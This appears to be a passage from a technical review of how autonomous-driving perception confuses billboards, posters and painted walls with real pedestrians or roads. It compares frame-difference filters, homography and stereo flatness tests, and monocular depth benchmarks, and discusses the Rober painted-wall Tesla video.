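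Levy and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may perform poorly with low-resolution images or in low light, but they expect autonomous vehicles to drive on adequately lit roads. That is optimistic, given how many pedestrians are hit after dark. They report no separate results for night driving.

They also acknowledge a problem when the car, the object and its background are all still. The two crops of a real person may then be almost identical, and the filter will classify the person as a picture. The researchers reply that the passengers of a stationary car are not in danger, but a car waiting at a crossing is about to move off, which puts a person standing in front of it at risk. A developer could avoid this by ignoring the filter's output until the car had been moving for a fraction of a second.

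The filter could also make the opposite error and accept a depiction as real if the image changes. All the depictions in the study came from billboards. A video advert shows a moving person against a moving background, so its crops would change much as those of a real scene do. An advert on the side of a moving bus, like the one in Sydney, may cause the same error if the figure is near the edge of the panel, where the crop would include some of the passing street. Levy and colleagues cite the bus as a reason for building the filter but did not test it on buses.

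### Newer detectors and driving models

The seven detectors use designs published between 2015 and 2018. Nobody appears to have repeated the billboard measurement on detectors from 2024 to 2026, or on the vision-language models, which process both images and text, that some developers now use for driving. It is hard to predict whether newer detectors would do better. They make more use of the whole scene, which could help them recognise a billboard, but they are also better at finding small and partly hidden people, which could lead them to detect more of the people pictured on it.

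The closest later test, *PHANTOM* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025), used the CARLA driving simulator. It placed flat pictures of vehicles on the road surface, distorted to look solid from the position of the car's camera. Faster R-CNN, YOLOv5 and SSD reported a vehicle in every frame once the car was within about 7 m, and RetinaNet did so at about 6 m. Averaged over the range from 3 to 9 m, the success rate was 71% for Faster R-CNN, 54% for SSD, 52% for YOLOv5 and 27% for RetinaNet.

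Shuvo and Hossain optimised their pictures to deceive a detector, so these are not rates for ordinary pictures, and the detectors are again fairly old. They attribute RetinaNet's low rate to its weaker performance in general, since its accuracy was 65–75% while the others reached 85–95%. The low rate of YOLOv3 with MobileNet on billboards may have the same cause.

Recent evaluations of detectors tend to group depictions with other false alarms. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) sorts false alarms into boxes of the wrong size, boxes in slightly the wrong place, and "ghost detections" unrelated to any pedestrian. A figure on a billboard would normally count as a ghost detection, like a tree or post mistaken for a person.

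Work on vision-language models has a similar gap. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) compares how often GPT-4o, GPT-4.5-preview and the open model LLaVA report objects that are not there in street images from nuScenes. The models had to list only objects on the road, so naming a person from a billboard would break the rules, but the comparison covers invented objects in general, not just those taken from pictures. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives an example of models that take video input describing road users who do not exist, but does not trace the error to a picture. GPT-4o's judgement of the simulated billboard with a stop sign is based on only one scene.

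In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested both older networks and vision-language driving models on 14 kinds of misleading scene, including shadows and reflections. They measured how well the systems perceived lanes, not whether the systems mistook pictures of people or vehicles for real ones.

Some evidence from outside driving suggests that newer models contain the information needed to tell a real object from an imitation. CLIP, OpenAI's 2021 model, converts images and sentences into lists of numbers that software can compare. In *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference Between an Object and a Look-alike?*, Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025) collected about 500 images of real objects and 700 of toys, statues, drawings and chance resemblances. They used CLIP to compare each image with one sentence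 about a real object and one about a look-alike. With the best pair of sentences, CLIP classified 81% of the images correctly, while answering "look-alike" every time would have been right for about 58%.

They then calculated the average difference between CLIP's numbers for look-alikes and for real objects, leaving out the category under test, and used it to adjust the sentences. The best results rose to about 95%, so CLIP's numbers evidently contained more information about the distinction than the original sentences could be used to detect. However, the 16 categories included cars but no people, and many of the look-alikes were solid, so the 95% can't be used as a rate for billboards.

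Models that control robots have made the billboard error in a laboratory. *PointVLA* (2025) describes a test in which a package of laundry detergent was replaced with a photo of it on a screen. OpenVLA and DexVLA, two models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, both tried to pick it up, and DexVLA kept trying. A third model, which also received 3D measurements of the scene, detected that the space was empty. The test used a single product seen from above, so it doesn't show how often the error occurs, but the two models that failed are several years newer than the detectors in the EyeDAS study.

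## Telling flat from solid by motion or a second camera

EyeDAS checks for changes between two frames without calculating where anything is. A more direct method is to measure whether the figure in the detector's box is flat, which takes two views from different positions. A moving car can get them from one camera at two moments or from two cameras at the same moment.

### One plane, one transformation

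When a camera photographs a flat surface from two positions, a single formula takes every point on the surface from its place in the first image to its place in the second. This formula is a homography. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Monocular Road Planar Parallax Estimation*, derive it for a driving camera as

H = K (R + T Nᵀ / h) K⁻¹

Here K contains the camera's focal length and image centre, R is the camera's rotation between the two views, and T is its movement. N is the direction the plane faces, and h is the camera's distance from it. Since N and h describe the whole plane, all its points share the same H, and a different plane has a different H.

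H is a grid of nine numbers, but only their ratios matter, which leaves eight unknowns. Each point matched between the two images supplies two equations, one horizontal and one vertical, so four points are enough to fix H. The remaining points on a figure can then be used to test whether it is flat. If they land where H maps them, the figure is flat. On a real person, points such as the nose and the far shoulder land elsewhere, and the size of the miss is parallax that no single plane could produce.

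Software can also use the road as the reference plane. Yuan and colleagues align two frames with the homography of the road surface, so that everything lying on the road coincides while anything standing on it remains shifted. *MonoPP* (2024) shows that this remaining shift grows with an object's height above the road.

Comparing images as the car moves would reveal that the pedestrian the Ben-Gurion group projected onto the road in front of a Tesla was flat. If a camera with a focal length of 1,500 pixels is 1.4 m above the road and a real pedestrian is 21 m straight ahead, a point on the thigh, 0.7 m above the road, appears 50 pixels below the horizon. A painted or projected point at the same place in the image would lie on the road 42 m away. After the car moves forward 1 m, the real thigh is 52.5 pixels below the horizon and the projected one is 51.2, a difference of 1.3 pixels.

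When the car is stationary, T is zero, so the term containing the surface vanishes and every stationary point fits the same formula, whatever its distance. A filter that relied only on the car's motion would then classify every stationary object as flat, including a person standing still in front of the car. Two cameras avoid this problem because they provide two views even when the car is not moving.

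### How large the signal is

With two cameras side by side, a point appears in slightly different places in the two images, and the shift is its disparity:

disparity = focal length × baseline / distance

*Object-Centric Stereo Ranging for Autonomous Driving* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of a truck whose cameras have a focal length of 2,000 pixels and are 0.3 m apart (the baseline). A vehicle 200 m away then has a disparity of only 3 pixels. For a car whose cameras have the same baseline and a focal length of 1,500 pixels, the disparity in pixels is 450 divided by the distance in metres.

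Two differences in disparity can show that a person is real. The first, relief, is between the nearest and farthest visible parts of the body, which are roughly 0.3 m apart in depth. The second, separation, is between the person and the background, here a wall 5 m behind them.

| Distance to the person | Disparity (pixels) | Difference from 0.3 m of relief | Difference from a wall 5 m behind |
|---|---|---|---|
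| 10 m | 45 | 1.35 | 15 |
| 20 m | 22.5 | 0.34 | 4.5 |
| 50 m | 9 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| 100 m | 4.5 | 0.01 | 0.2 |

For a poster on the wall, the last two columns are zero. If the software needs a difference of one pixel, it can detect relief up to about 12 m away and separation up to 45 m. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 23 m to stop, including half a second before it starts braking at 6 m/s². At that speed, the software can detect separation soon enough for the car to stop, but not relief. At 100 km/h the car needs about 78 m, so it can't stop in time using either.

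The same geometry determines the error in a distance estimate. Levine (2022), in *Towards Safe, Real-Time Systems*, uses the standard result that this error equals the disparity error times the distance squared, divided by the product of focal length and baseline. For the cameras of KITTI, a widely used set of German driving scenes, he expects an error of about 0.28 m at 10 m. In the example here, a disparity error of one pixel produces a distance error of 0.22 m at 10 m and 5.6 m at 50 m. The error at 50 m is larger than the gap between the person and the wall.

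Software may be able to measure differences of less than a pixel, because a person 50 m away still covers several hundred pixels. Huang proposes pooling the pixels in a detector's box to get one disparity for the whole object, which averages out some of the random error. If the cameras have drifted out of alignment in a way that shifts all disparities equally, comparing the object with the wall cancels the shift. Pooling helps less with relief, because averaging over the body removes the differences in depth across it.

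A single moving camera gets a usable baseline only for things to the side of its path. Suppose the person in front of the wall is 50 m ahead and 3 m to the side. After the car has driven 5 m, the person's image has moved outwards by 10 pixels and the image of the wall beside it by 9. A second camera 0.3 m away would give about the same one-pixel difference. But Yuan and colleagues' equations show that this parallax shrinks to zero at the point the car is driving towards. A person standing in the middle of the lane has no sideways parallax, and only the parts of the body well above or below the camera shift vertically. A single camera is therefore worst at judging people directly in the car's path, where a mistake matters most.

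### Eight images and a plane

In a study published online in October 2022, Gomez-Donoso and colleagues at the University of Alicante built a flatness test that needs only one ordinary camera and tried it on real pictures of people. Their software takes eight images from the moving camera and applies structure from motion, which matches points across the images to work out where the camera was for each image and where each point is in 3D. YOLOv3 draws a box around everything in the last image that looks like a person. The software projects the 3D points back into that image and keeps those inside each box. To remove the background, it then discards points too far from the average depth.

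For each box, the software then picks three of the remaining points at random, fits a plane through them and counts how many of the other points lie close to it. It does this 1,000 times and keeps the plane with the most points. If that plane is roughly upright and contains more than a fixed share of the points, the software classifies the figure as a depiction.

This test discards the background, so it can't use separation and relies on relief, which fades at a shorter distance. The study doesn't report results by distance, so it doesn't show what that distance is.

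The group first chose its settings in a simulator, using 3D models of people and flat panels with photographs of people on them. The best settings correctly classified 99.29% of the 3D models, all the panels parallel to the car's camera, and 98.13% of the panels at 45 degrees. Real images were harder to classify because the reconstructions contained more noise, which makes a panel look less flat. The group took its own test images with a smartphone, from where a vehicle would be, and adjusted the method in several steps.

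| Version | Points that must lie on the plane | Tolerance | People classified correctly | Depictions classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings from the simulator | 80% | 0.02 | 94.6% | 75.86% |
| Smaller share of points | 50% | 0.02 | 89.2% | 93.1% |
| Moving people and the upright check added | 50% | 0.02 | 100% | 73.33% |
| Looser tolerance | 50% | 0.06 | 97.83% | 86.67% |

The first two rows cover 37 people standing still, and the last two add nine who were moving. The first two percentages for depictions are consistent with a total of 29 pictures, although the paper gives 30. The tolerance has no unit because structure from motion with one camera recovers the shape of a scene but not its size.

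The last row gives the main result, with 45 of 46 people and 26 of 30 depictions classified correctly. With so few pictures, the true rate for depictions could be from about 70% to 95%. Both rates are probably also too high, since the group chose the settings using the same 76 examples. In EyeDAS's mix of 950 real objects and 50 depictions, a filter with these rates would remove about 43 of the depictions and about 21 of the real people, a poor trade-off for a car that has to brake for pedestrians.

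In a separate check on the University of Sydney's driving dataset, the filter kept 182 of 185 pedestrians, or 98.4%. This supports the first figure, since losing three people in 185 is close to losing one in 46. The test did not measure how well the filter rejects pictures, because the dataset contained no depictions.

The group also compared the plane test with PointNet++, a network that classifies sets of 3D points. PointNet++ correctly classified 54.5% of the people and 98% of the depictions in the smartphone images, but only 22.22% of the people in the Sydney data, so it evidently rejected most inputs. However, the group used weights from ModelNet, a collection of clean 3D models of objects, and did not retrain the network on the sparse, noisy points that structure from motion produces. The comparison shows that a network trained on clean models does not transfer to this task, but it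 does not show how well a retrained network would do.

#### People who move

Structure from motion assumes that only the camera moves. A walking person breaks this assumption, so the reconstruction is a scattered cloud of points. This failure helps the Alicante method, which keeps the person as a real detection because the cloud is not flat. If the plane that best fits the cloud is horizontal, the upright check also prevents the person from being rejected as a picture. The method kept all nine moving people.

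Suppose the car is doing 10 m/s and a bus with an advert on its back is ahead, doing 5 m/s in the same direction. The car approaches the bus at half the speed at which it approaches stationary objects, so the advert appears twice as far away and twice as large, but still flat. The filter should reject it. If the bus turns or brakes during the eight images, the points may scatter as a walking person's do, and the filter would accept the picture as a pedestrian. If the bus moves at the car's speed, there is no parallax. Two synchronised cameras avoid these problems. They would also show that a video advert is flat, whereas a moving picture could mislead EyeDAS's comparison of frames.

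### Whether the answer comes in time

The Alicante paper gives no running time, and the group had not yet tried the method in a vehicle. Even with instant computation, collecting eight images at 30 frames a second takes 0.23 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 3.2 m. Spacing the images further apart to get more parallax would take longer.

In the earlier example of a pedestrian who appears 25 m ahead, the brakes must act within about 0.64 seconds for the car to stop in time. Capturing the images would take more than a third of that, before the software began matching points. The group used OpenSfM, which reconstructs scenes from collections of photographs. Its final step adjusts all the camera positions and points together, which is slow on a car's computer.

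Most billboards do not appear suddenly, though. A car that first detects a figure 60 m away has about 2.5 seconds before the figure is 25 m away, enough to finish the test. A figure that comes into view only at 25 m could be a person stepping out from behind a van, so the car should brake without waiting for any filter.

Stereo software also used to be too slow for this, but recent work has largely solved that problem. FoundationStereo, a network that works on unfamiliar scenes without retraining, takes about half a second per pair of images on an NVIDIA 3090 desktop graphics card. In *Fast-FoundationStereo*, Wen, Dewan and Birchfield (2025) cut this to 49 milliseconds, or 21 with software that optimises the network for the card. They trained a smaller network to imitate parts of the large one, searched for faster designs for the stage that compares the two images, and removed connections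 that contributed little. *Lite Any Stereo* (2025) reports 4 to 9 milliseconds at KITTI's image size, depending on the graphics card. A car's computer is usually less powerful than these cards, but the delay is now small compared with the 200 milliseconds that EyeDAS spends waiting for its second frame.

### What current stereo systems measure

On KITTI's 2015 test scenes, Wen and colleagues' fast network was wrong by more than one pixel on 19.6% of scored pixels, and by more than three on 3.4%. On the 2012 scenes, it was wrong by more than one pixel on 8.5%. With errors of this size, a 15-pixel gap between a person and a wall is obvious at 10 m, but the 1.35 pixels of relief at that distance are close to the noise.

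Distance is harder to estimate from camera images at longer ranges. For *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving*, Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues (2026) recorded three German cities with lidar that reaches beyond 400 m and used it to check networks' distance estimates from camera images. None of the networks had trained on these recordings. The table compares the most accurate stereo network with the two single-image networks that did best at different ranges.

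| Average error in distance | 0–100 m | 100–200 m | Over 200 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoundationStereo, two cameras | 13.1% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| MapAnything, one image | 15.3% | 51.6% | 77.8% |
| UniDAC, one image | 39.3% | 32.7% | 56.7% |

The second camera makes little difference to the average error within 100 m but a large difference beyond that. An error of 13% at 50 m would be 6.5 m, again more than the gap between the person and the wall. The wall test might still work at that distance, because a few very large errors can dominate an average, and an error that shifts both distance estimates equally doesn't affect the test. Checking this would require scoring the difference in distance between a figure and its immediate background, with posters among the figures, but these benchmarks score each pixel's distance.

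FoundationStereo also uses a network trained to estimate depth from single images, which helps where the two views are hard to match, such as on blank walls and glass. But because that network has learned what people look like, it could also give a flat photograph of a person some of a real person's depth. A flatness test should therefore be checked on actual posters before anyone relies on a stereo network's general accuracy.

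Trucks need the longest range. Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *TruckDrive* that a fully loaded truck at 120 km/h needs more than 150 to 200 m to stop, and that seeing 80 m ahead gives it only about 2.4 seconds of warning. Beyond 150 m, the driving models they tested performed 31% to 99% worse on tasks involving 3D perception. At 150 m, the stereo pair in the earlier example would separate a person from a wall 5 m behind by a tenth of a pixel. Raising that to the 0.8 pixels available at 50 m would take a focal length of about 3,700 pixels and cameras 1 m apart. A truck's cab is wide enough for such a pair, but the cameras are harder to keep aligned the farther apart they are.

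Developers could also give the stereo measurements to the object detector itself instead of building a separate filter. Levine tried this for vehicles on KITTI. To keep the input the same size, he reduced each colour from eight bits to five and used the nine spare bits for each pixel's height, calculated from the disparity. The detector's average precision, a score that combines how many vehicles it finds with how many of its detections are right, rose from 0.605 to 0.907. A detector with this input would have the evidence it needs to recognise a poster, but to learn to use it, the detector would need training labels that count reporting a poster as an error.

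### When flatness is the wrong question

Better cameras would extend the range of the test, but some objects would defeat it even if every distance were exact.

| In front of the car | Relief in the figure | Separation from the background | What the car should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person standing clear of a wall | Yes | Yes | Treat as a person |
| Person leaning against a wall | Yes | Almost none | Treat as a person |
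| Poster on a wall | None | None | Ignore |
| Cardboard cut-out on the pavement | None | Yes | Ignore, unless it is in the way |
| Person's reflection in a shop window | Yes | Yes | Ignore |
| Stop sign on a post | None | Yes | Obey |
| Stop sign fixed to a wall | None | None | Obey |

A person leaning against a wall is the most dangerous case, because the separation test fails at any distance and relief is measurable only from close by. Gomez-Donoso and colleagues saw their method fail this way when points from the wall stayed in the box and formed the largest plane. They suggest outlining each person exactly instead of using a rectangular box, which takes more computation. That would exclude the wall's points, but the person's relief would still be just as small. Until the car is close enough to measure relief, a cautious filter should treat a figure with no separation as undecided and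 keep the detection.

A cardboard cut-out, by contrast, is flat but stands clear of its background. The signal that works at long range therefore leads the car to classify it as a person, and the car can detect that it is flat only at about 12 m. Braking for it is a tolerable mistake, since cut-outs are rare near roads and one standing in the lane is an obstacle anyway.

Neither motion nor a second camera can distinguish a reflected person from a real one. A flat window acts as a mirror, so the reflected person appears at a definite distance behind the glass, with the full depth of a body. Two cameras would both measure this same apparent person. Gomez-Donoso and colleagues report that their method is prone to fail on reflections in shop windows. Lidar or a map showing a building there could reveal that nobody can be standing at that spot.

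Developers can't apply the test to road signs, because real signs are flat too, and one mounted on a wall isn't separated from its background either. They could limit the test to people, animals and vehicles, but some vehicles have little relief. The back of a box trailer is a nearly flat panel about 2.5 m wide, so a relief test could classify it as a picture of a truck. Only its separation from the road and traffic beyond would show that there is an obstacle in the car's path.

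## Flat scenes that fool depth estimation

Measuring whether something is flat takes two views, but monocular depth estimation uses a trained network to predict the distance of every pixel in a single photograph. If the depth map were accurate, software could compare it with the detector's boxes and discard any "person" who was flat against the side of a bus. But a single still image contains no parallax, so the network has to infer distance from appearance, and a good picture of a street can look much the same as a real one.

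### How a network reads depth into a picture

Developers train a depth network on photographs with known distances, usually from lidar, stereo cameras or computer-generated scenes. The loss penalises wrong distances, so the network learns how scenes are usually laid out. It learns that roads run away from the camera to the horizon, that the sky is far off, and that people have rounded bodies and stand in front of their background. *The 3D Mirage* (Nguyen, Xu and Huang, 2025) calls such regularities learned priors.

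On a level road, the distance to a point is the focal length times the camera's height, divided by the number of pixels between the point and the horizon. For a camera 1.4 m above the road with a focal length of 1,500 pixels, a point 21 pixels below the horizon is 1,500 × 1.4 / 21 = 100 m away. A network can learn this relationship without being given the formula, because almost every road in its training images follows it. A wall 36 m ahead could be painted so that its picture of the road lines up with the real one. The paint 21 pixels below the horizon would be 36 m away, but a network that relies on the relationship would place it at 100 m, and the wall would be missing from the depth map.

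A picture of a person causes the opposite error. If a poster shows a man standing in a street, the network may give the man a rounded body and place the printed street several metres behind him. The depth map then shows relief and separation, which distinguish a person from a poster in a stereo pair, even though the poster is flat. A filter that used this map would keep the poster as a real person. The depth map would agree with the detector, but this would be weak evidence that the person is real, since both are derived from the same pixels and much the same cues.

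Unlike training with ignore regions, training on lidar gives the network the correct depth for a poster, because lidar measures the poster as flat. But posters are rare in most training sets. Some developers also train on depth maps that another network predicted, which passes on that network's mistakes.

### Errors on paintings, prints and screens

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, collected almost 3,000 scenes in which something flat seems to have depth. The scenes cover five kinds of illusion: paintings on walls and floors, pictures on paper, videos playing on screens, holograms, and mirrors or other reflective surfaces. The training set has 178,912 frames, of which 176,530 come from videos on the web. The other 2,382 come from mirror videos that the researchers made with generators such as OpenAI's Sora, because mirror videos were hard to find by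 searching.

The researchers first tried to label the web frames with Depth Anything V2, a widely used monocular network, but found its depth "completely wrong" on the illusions. So they outlined each picture and a neighbouring part of the same surface, such as the bare wall around a mural. They then fitted a plane to the neighbouring part and extended it across the picture. The videos lacked the second view that a stereo network needs, so they created one by shifting each pixel sideways by its disparity and filling the gaps.

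The 617 test frames are real recordings from 72 scenes, made with a stereo camera and a lidar depth camera fixed together. They include paintings, printed pictures and screens, but no holograms or mirrors. The paper reports errors for all the frames combined, not for each kind of illusion. The table shows only some of the models. Its first two error columns give the share of pixels whose disparity is wrong by more than two and more than five pixels, respectively.

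| Model | Input | Wrong by more than 2 pixels | Wrong by more than 5 pixels | Average error in distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | One image | 61.5% | 30.6% | 14% |
| Marigold | One image | 65.7% | 53.2% | 45% |
| Depth Pro | One image | 87.1% | 62.4% | 28% |
| Depth Pro, rescaled | One image, plus true depth | 45.0% | 24.7% | 9% |
| DUSt3R | Several views | 52.9% | 36.6% | 25% |
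| VGGT | Several views | 53.3% | 37.2% | 13% |
| RAFT-Stereo | Two cameras | 24.3% | 3.0% | 4% |
| Selective-RAFT | Two cameras | 23.5% | 2.6% | 3% |
| StereoAnything | Two cameras | 29.0% | 6.5% | 11% |
| The study's fusion model | Two cameras | 26.7% | 3.6% | 3% |

Part of a monocular network's error comes from the overall scale, which a single photograph does not determine. For the rescaled row, the researchers used lidar measurements to correct the scale and offset of Depth Pro's map, which cut its average disparity error from 12.3 pixels to 4.4. A car without lidar could not make this correction, and even with it, 45% of the pixels had disparity errors of more than two pixels because the network had the scene's shape wrong.

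These depth errors can also affect detection. The researchers ran YOLO3D, a detector that draws three-dimensional boxes, on the real frames and published examples of its mistakes. They gave no error rate, so it is unclear how often a wrong depth map would cause the detector to mistake a poster for a pedestrian.

### Whether a second camera is fooled as well

Yao and colleagues conclude that monocular, stereo and multi-view methods "are all fooled" by these illusions. Nguyen and colleagues interpret the same results differently, saying that ordinary stereo networks already do very well on highly textured illusions because the texture matches between the two views.

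For paintings, prints and screens, the table supports Nguyen and colleagues. Selective-RAFT was off by more than five pixels on 2.6% of pixels, compared with 30.6% for Depth Anything V2. It also had slightly lower disparity errors than the model Yao and colleagues designed for the problem. A stereo network finds the same brushstroke in both images and measures its shift, which depends on the distance to the wall, not on what the brushstroke depicts. A detailed picture helps because it gives the network more to match than a blank wall would.

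Selective-RAFT's estimates were still off by more than two pixels at almost a quarter of the pixels. Some of that error may come from the reference depth, because the lidar camera had a lower resolution than the stereo camera and the researchers had to enlarge its depth maps.

Yao and colleagues are right about glass and other transparent surfaces. They had no real mirror scenes, so they used Booster, an existing dataset of transparent and shiny objects, as the nearest substitute.

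| Model | Transparent regions, wrong by more than 2 pixels | Other regions |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | 78.0% | 47.3% |
| VGGT | 72.2% | 32.3% |
| RAFT-Stereo | 67.8% | 13.1% |
| The study's fusion model | 56.8% | 10.1% |

RAFT-Stereo's share of wrong pixels was five times as high on transparent regions as elsewhere. Two cameras pointed at a window measure the distance to the room behind it or to the reflection in it, instead of to the glass. Stereo networks fail here because of the material, whereas single-image networks fail on pictures because of what the pictures show. The claim that every approach is fooled is therefore true only if it counts both kinds of failure.

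DUSt3R and VGGT are large networks that reconstruct a scene from several views, yet on the flat pictures they did almost as badly as the single-image networks. Yao and colleagues attribute this to a strong monocular bias. A second view evidently helps only if the network gives more weight to the match between the views than to its learned assumptions about the scene. The comparison did not include FoundationStereo, which contains a monocular network.

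It is unclear whether Yao and colleagues fine-tuned the rival stereo networks on their illusions before testing. They write that they fine-tuned "the models", which could include the rivals, but Nguyen and colleagues, who reprint the results, mark the rivals as not fine-tuned. If the rivals did train on illusions, part of their success came from that training. The geometry still gives a good reason to expect stereo to succeed on pictures without such training.

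The scenes were also close to the camera. Nguyen and colleagues describe them as table tops and indoor walls, so the results do not cover a billboard across a road.

### A language model that looks for glass

Because stereo fails on glass and monocular depth fails on pictures, Yao and colleagues built a model that chooses between them at each pixel. One branch estimates disparity from the two cameras, and the other runs Depth Anything V2 on the left image alone. Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, then receives the photograph, both depth maps and a written question about whether the scene contains transparent or reflective objects, such as mirrors, windows or showcases, and where their corners are.

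The software passes the numbers inside the vision-language model, not its written answer, to a second large network adapted from an image generator. This network produces a confidence map showing where the stereo result is reliable. In training, the target confidence was high wherever the stereo error was below five pixels.

The monocular map has no reliable scale, so the software stretches and shifts it to fit the stereo map. Where stereo is unreliable, the software uses the stretch and shift from nearby areas where stereo is reliable, such as the wall around a window. A final network combines the two maps.

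On Booster's transparent regions, the stereo branch alone was off by more than two pixels on 80.4% of pixels. Adding the monocular branch with a simpler way of combining the two lowered this to 68.5%, and the vision-language model lowered it to 56.8%. The researchers credit the second improvement to the model's common sense. But that step also added the network from the image generator, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of understanding the scene from that of a much larger system.

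The vision-language model is asked only about glass and reflections, not pictures, because the researchers found misleading pictures too varied to describe in a sentence. For pictures, the fusion model relies mainly on the stereo branch, and the first table shows no improvement over stereo alone.

When they collected the data, they did ask a larger version of Qwen2-VL questions such as whether a frame showed flat art or a screen playing a 3D scene, and they used its answers to cut 52 million frames to 1.4 million. People then cut these to about 236,000, partly to remove blurred and obstructed frames, so the numbers don't measure how well the model recognises pictures. Still, a developer could ask a vision-language model a similar question about each person a detector reports.

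Running such a model in a car would be difficult. The version in the fusion model has about seven billion weights, compared with about one million in GhostBusters, and Nguyen and colleagues object to the amount of computation it needs. Running it only on doubtful detections would be more practical, as long as the car did not wait for the answer before braking.

### 3D-Mirage and its two scores

Nguyen and colleagues released the 3D-Mirage benchmark in December 2025 and later revised the paper. The benchmark contains 468 real photographs of street art, murals and large advertisements that seem to have depth. About 80% show outdoor scenes, but only about 8%, or some 37 scenes, resemble billboards. People outlined each illusion, leaving out any real person or object in front of it.

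The researchers made four random crops of each photograph, all centred on the illusion, which gives 1,872 pairs of full and cropped views. The illusion fills at least 40% of each crop. The crops imitate a camera with a narrow or partly blocked view.

The photographs had no measured depth, so the researchers scored the depth maps by their shape. On a flat surface, depth changes at a steady rate from one pixel to the next. Depth values of 10, 11, 12 and 13 rise in equal steps, so the difference between steps is zero. Values of 10, 11, 15 and 16 rise by 1, then 4, then 1, and these uneven steps indicate an edge or a bump. Their first measure, the Deviation Composite Score, adds up the largest tenth of these differences inside the outline and combines the results for the full and cropped views. A low score means the depth map shows a smooth surface.

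The second measure, the Confusion Composite Score, compares the average change in the full view with the average change in the crop. The score is zero if the surroundings don't affect the depth map.

Neither score can distinguish a false bump 2 cm high from one 2 m high, because the software first stretches the depth values inside each outline to a common range. Both scores can also be low when the depth is smooth but wrong. In the kind of map that Depth Anything V2 produces, a road running to the horizon is an even slope. If the network gave a road painted on a wall the depth of a real one, that part of the wall would score close to zero, although a car relying on the map would hit it. Nguyen and colleagues likewise warn that a low score does not guarantee correct distances.

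#### Illusions against a control

To test whether the deviation score responds to illusions, the researchers used an AI image editor to replace the illusions in four scenes with ordinary surfaces. The originals scored about 861 and the edited versions about 54. Adding random noise to the edited versions raised their score to at most 65.

This is good evidence that the score responds to more than noise and cropping, but it comes from only four scenes and 16 crops. The editing may also have replaced a busy surface with a plainer one. An equally busy flat pattern that suggests no depth, such as a patterned carpet, would be a better control because it would separate the effect of the illusion from that of strong lines and colours.

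All the networks tested had far higher deviation scores than the edited scenes. The large version of Depth Anything V2 scored 995, while its predecessor scored 495. Nguyen and colleagues think the newer network scores worse because it predicts finer detail, including details of depth that isn't there. Progress on ordinary depth benchmarks therefore does not necessarily reduce this error.

#### What cropping does

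The Depth Anything networks generally produced more false structure in the crops than in the full views. In one driving scene, Depth Anything V2 treated a painted stretch of road as flat when given the whole photograph, but produced raised obstacles when given only the painted part. The network evidently uses the surroundings to recognise a flat surface, at least sometimes.

A filter for posters should therefore run the depth network on the whole frame and cut out the person afterwards, instead of running it on the contents of the detector's box. This helps only while the surroundings are in view, and the clues that the picture is on a panel disappear as the car gets closer. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an image 1,280 pixels wide, a panel 6 m across fills 23% of the width at 20 m and 94% at 5 m.

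#### What fine-tuning achieves

The researchers then tried to correct the large version of Depth Anything V2. They kept its original weights and added about four million trainable ones. Inside each illusion, the loss penalised bends in the depth map and pulled it towards planes fitted to the surface just outside the outline. Elsewhere, the loss penalised departures from the original network's output. The researchers mixed ordinary street photographs in with the illusions to discourage the network from flattening everything.

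They trained on 421 scenes and kept 47 for testing. The deviation score fell by 94%, from 995 to 59, and the confusion score fell by 87%. A large fall in the deviation score was to be expected, because the loss penalised much the same bends that the score counts.

The real test frames from Yao and colleagues are a more independent check because the network had not trained on them. The share of pixels off by more than two pixels fell from 61.5% to 26.7%, close to the stereo result. However, the researchers used the true depth to set the map's scale and offset, which a stereo network does not need. The corrected network also made more large errors than Selective-RAFT, with 6.6% of pixels off by more than five pixels, compared with 2.6%.

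The deviation score is not reliable on its own. When the researchers fine-tuned the network's whole encoder, which extracts features from the image, the score fell to 28, about half that of their own method. But on a separate test of which of two points is nearer, this network was right only 58.5% of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 96.1% for their method. The fully fine-tuned network had reduced false depth largely by losing its ability to estimate real depth.

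Even the better version could flatten potholes, kerbs or speed bumps, which a car needs to detect. These are small changes in the shape of a nearly flat surface, and the researchers have not tested it on them. It also failed on an illusion that was distant and photorealistic, as a photographic billboard is to an approaching car. If billboards are as common among the 47 test scenes as in the whole set, only about four of the scenes show one, so the 94% is mainly a result for street art.

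Pictures on the road can also deceive a detector that uses no depth map. In Shuvo and Hossain's simulation, pictures of distorted vehicles did so at speeds from 20 to 50 mph. At close range, the pictures' average success rate was 71% in sunny or cloudy weather, 56% in rain and 63% at night.

### A wall painted as an open road

The best-known demonstration of a picture hiding an obstacle is a March 2025 video by Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer. He put up a wall across a road, with a picture of the road continuing on it, and drove a Tesla Model Y towards it on Autopilot. According to Popular Science's *Man tests if Tesla on Autopilot will slam through foam wall*, the wall was Styrofoam and the car went through it at 40 mph (64 km/h). A Lexus RX prototype with lidar stopped before the wall.

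Rober used basic Autopilot, not Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving software. PetaPixel's *Tesla Autopilot Car Drove Into a Giant Photo of a Road* (2025), citing Forbes, adds that it was an older version of Autopilot. The result therefore does not show how Tesla's best software of the time would have reacted.

In the video's other runs, the same car stopped for a child-sized mannequin in clear conditions, even with lights shining at the camera, but not in fog or heavy rain. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot drives into Wile E Coyote fake road wall* (2025) called the wall scenario unrealistic but useful for illustrating how cameras differ from lidar. The fog and rain runs are closer to everyday driving, but they test how the car handles poor visibility, not whether its software can tell a picture from a real scene.

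#### What critics said

An update to *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall (Updated)* (George, 2025) lists problems The Verge had raised: Autopilot appeared to be off during parts of the test, Rober had used several takes, and Luminar, the lidar company whose technology was in the Lexus, had promoted the video. Others accused Rober of taking money from Luminar, an allegation that Hagerty's *Never Stop Driving #137* reported but did not endorse.

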